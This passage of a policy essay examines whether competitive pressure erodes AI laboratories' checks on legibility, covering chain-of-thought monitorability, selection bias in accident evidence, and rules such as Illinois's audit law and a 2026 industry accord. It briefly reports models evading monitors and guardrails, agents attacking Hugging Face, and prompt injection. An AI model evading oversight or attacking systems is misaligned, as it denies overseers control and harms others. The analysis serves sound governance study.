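The third premise is partly false for chains of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of a model's reasoning AI vendors show their customers. Anthropic can return the raw text. OpenAI shows only summaries and says this is a deliberate safety measure. Google displays the full reasoning in its console, but its API returns only a cryptographically signed token.

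A customer who receives the raw text can judge whether she can follow it, but not whether it is complete. She also can't see whether engineers read the code behind the model or recorded why they designed it that way. Most of the laboratories' internal test results are private too. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past monitors or guardrails, mostly without publishing the results.

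*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish data on how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. This would let each laboratory see whether its rivals were keeping their models monitorable. But the paper concedes that reputational pressure alone may not be enough, because OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor.

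The argument could therefore hold without its third premise. A customer who knows that a model is hard to monitor may still buy it if it is cheap and good at her work, since most of the harm from a rare failure may fall on others. Drivers in New York had a similar reason to choose lenient garages.

### Has verification usually eroded?

The evidence for the fourth premise comes largely from accidents. Suppose 100 firms skip a check and five of them have a disaster. Investigators examine those five and find that each had skipped the check. Nobody investigates the other 95, which may have saved money without hurting anyone. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that skipping the check leads to disaster, although only 5% of the firms that skipped it had one.

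The same bias affects estimates of how often firms cut checks, which the fourth premise is about. The table compares two invented industries in which 5% of firms that let the check erode have a disaster and firms that keep it have none.

| Firms under pressure | Firms whose check erodes | Disasters | Inquiries that find an eroded check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 45 | 45 of 45 |

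Verification has usually eroded in the second industry but not in the first. A historian who studied five inquiries from each couldn't tell the two industries apart. To learn whether the check affected the failure rate, she would also have to look at the firms that kept it. If 45 of the 900 firms that kept it in the first industry had also had disasters, their failure rate would have been 5%, the same as for the firms that dropped it.

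Studying disasters doesn't show that erosion is rare either, because most firms that cut verification go unnoticed. News about AI is similarly biased because, as *Profitable Panic* points out, nobody reports on the AI systems that work without incident.

Barkett and his colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how these mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review is good evidence that normalization can happen in many kinds of organization, but it can't show what share of organizations normalize danger, because it covered studies that applied the concept to high-risk industries.

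Studies that didn't start from a disaster are more useful here, and their results are mixed. The studies of Gujarat's auditors and New York's garages found leniency, but Catherine Hausman's study found no decline in safety at American nuclear plants that moved into competitive electricity markets. Researchers tend to look for cheating where they suspect it, so these settings aren't a random sample of industries.

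Hausman's study is also the only one of the three about competition among producers, which is the kind AI laboratories face. It counts against the fourth premise, but not very strongly, because a regulator and an industry inspection body were watching those plants. The record as a whole supports only the weaker premise that pressure often, rather than usually, erodes verification.

Several of the best-known cases also had little to do with market rivalry. NASA was under pressure to meet a space station deadline before it lost Columbia. The regulator that let Davis-Besse keep running had nothing to sell, but it wanted to spare plants unnecessary burdens. AI laboratories have both deadlines and rivals. Moving AI development into a single national project would remove the commercial rivals but might leave the schedule pressure as strong as ever. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing governments'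 AI programmes with commercial laboratories to find out whether safety commitments erode differently.

### A test that doesn't need a disaster

Because the full evidence for normalization appears only after a failure, Barkett and his colleagues propose a test that could be run now. Researchers would collect every revision of the laboratories' safety policies and compare the dates with those of competitors' releases and new safety findings. The revisions should follow safety findings if laboratories are learning, but if they are normalizing danger, the revisions should follow competitors' releases and the wording should become more permissive over time.

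The events of 2026 fit both patterns, but there are too few of them to decide between the two. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause and explained the change by what rivals would do, which looks like a response to competition. OpenAI seems to have learned from an incident, since it extended its monitoring of training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The test also needs tighter definitions. Barkett and his colleagues expect a laboratory to strengthen or qualify its capability thresholds if it is learning, but a qualification can loosen a rule. Releases and safety findings come so close together that a single revision may follow both. Researchers could reduce these problems by fixing the definitions in advance and asking people who don't know the dates to judge whether each change made a policy stricter.

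Others have applied Vaughan's idea to the companies that use AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. Willison doubts that anyone will care about this weakness until an attack causes serious economic harm. If he is right, companies are treating the absence of such an attack as evidence of safety, much as NASA treated each safe shuttle return. But this example concerns trust in a finished product, so it provides little evidence about whether laboratories will keep their own work legible.

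### How AI laboratories differ from the precedents

Even if verification had usually eroded elsewhere, AI laboratories might be different. Some differences make erosion more likely, and others make it less likely.

AI development moves much faster than the older industries. Alaska Airlines took 11 years to nearly double the interval between its jackscrew measurements. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every two months, and each is 5% less legible than the last. Each loss might seem too small to worry about, but after ten releases, or 20 months, the models would be about 40% less legible. Fast releases also give people more chances to notice and reverse a decline, provided they compare each model with a fixed baseline. If they compare it only with the previous model, speed makes erosion more likely.

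A fixed baseline is hard to choose because AI has no settled standard for how much of a model's reasoning must appear in its chain of thought, or how many engineers should understand a given piece of code. NASA's engineers, by contrast, started from a clear expectation that hot gas would not touch the O-rings. Barkett and colleagues warn that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. Laboratories can then lower their requirements more easily, with less chance that anyone can prove they have done so.

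AI failures also leave less physical evidence. Engineers could measure how deeply gas had eroded an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in a model is a warning or normal variation. Barkett and his colleagues think this strengthens their concern, since people can't correct problems they can't see. They are probably right, but laboratories can keep a copy of a model and run it through the same situation a thousand times, which NASA could not do with a shuttle launch.

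AI may also make checking cheaper, which would favour keeping the checks. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each catch 60% of faults. If they miss faults independently, only 16% get past both. If they miss the same faults, 40% get past both, and the AI reviewer catches nothing the human would have missed. A laboratory can measure the overlap by planting known faults in a random sample of its code. Without such tests, a cheap AI check could make erosion more likely, because managers would feel safer dropping human review.

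The small number of leading laboratories probably makes erosion less likely. New York had too many garages for them to watch one another, but a few laboratories can study each other's models and negotiate an agreement. American nuclear operators accepted inspections by their peers partly because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. But a small group can also agree to do less, as the three German carmakers did. If one laboratory releases a cheaper model with less readable reasoning, the others will notice and may copy it.

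People in AI also know more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Laboratories employ large safety teams and publish warnings about their own products, which should make erosion less likely. Barkett and his colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures stay the same, but admit that this is hard to prove. The Columbia accident gives their view some support, because everyone at NASA already knew about Challenger.

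The last difference is the size of the possible damage. The US Navy created SUBSAFE after losing Thresher, and Congress changed aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes. Barkett and his colleagues warn that an AI disaster might be too large to recover from or too obscure to explain, so nobody could learn from it. That would remove one of the main ways industries have restored their checks. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, however, compares AI to electricity and the internet. If the comparison is right, smaller failures will probably come first, and people can learn from them.

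### Does any current rule protect legibility?

Some of the programmes that kept their checks gave someone not bound by the schedule the power to refuse approval. Illinois has come closest of the American states to requiring outside checks on AI laboratories. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies with revenue above $500 million that develop the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no comparable audit requirement.

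The framework and audit rules don't require anyone to keep code, research or reasoning legible. Each framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer could meet this requirement by monitoring what a model does, without being able to follow why the model does it.

A developer's own promises could still make legibility a legal requirement. If a company wrote into its framework that people would review all AI-written code, Illinois law would require it to keep that promise, and the auditor would check. The company could drop the promise only by publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days, which would make public a change that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the auditor would have no such promise to check if the company never made one, so the law also gives laboratories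 a reason to leave legibility out of their frameworks.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system, and this weakens the audit. The Illinois law improves on that system by forbidding payment that depends on the results and giving auditors access to the materials they need. But its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, would do little to deter a laboratory that could save $50 million with a less readable model.

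The European Union's AI Act goes further on one kind of legibility by generally requiring companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document their key design choices, including their reasons and assumptions, and to give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can also evaluate a model directly and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. The documentation rule covers part of what agile software teams stopped writing down, but it doesn't set a minimum for how readable a model's reasoning must be. The Act also focuses on models that companies put on the market, while much AI-produced code and research never leaves the laboratory.

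Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The four layers do not include legibility. The controls must monitor whether models behave as intended. A company might do that by reading chains of thought, but it could also rely on records of the models' actions.

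The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under very different standards.

Still, the accord has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also promised to meet regularly to agree on best practices. The accord doesn't require them to adopt a shared legibility rule, but they could use those meetings to do so, which would answer the worry that each laboratory would bear the burden alone.

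Liability could make legibility more valuable without requiring it. A federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it has 120 days to report. Some people want strict liability, which would apply even to a careful laboratory. A laboratory that expected to pay damages would have more reason to understand its own models. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, and that it could restrict open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. It would also help least with the largest disasters, because a laboratory can't pay more than it has.
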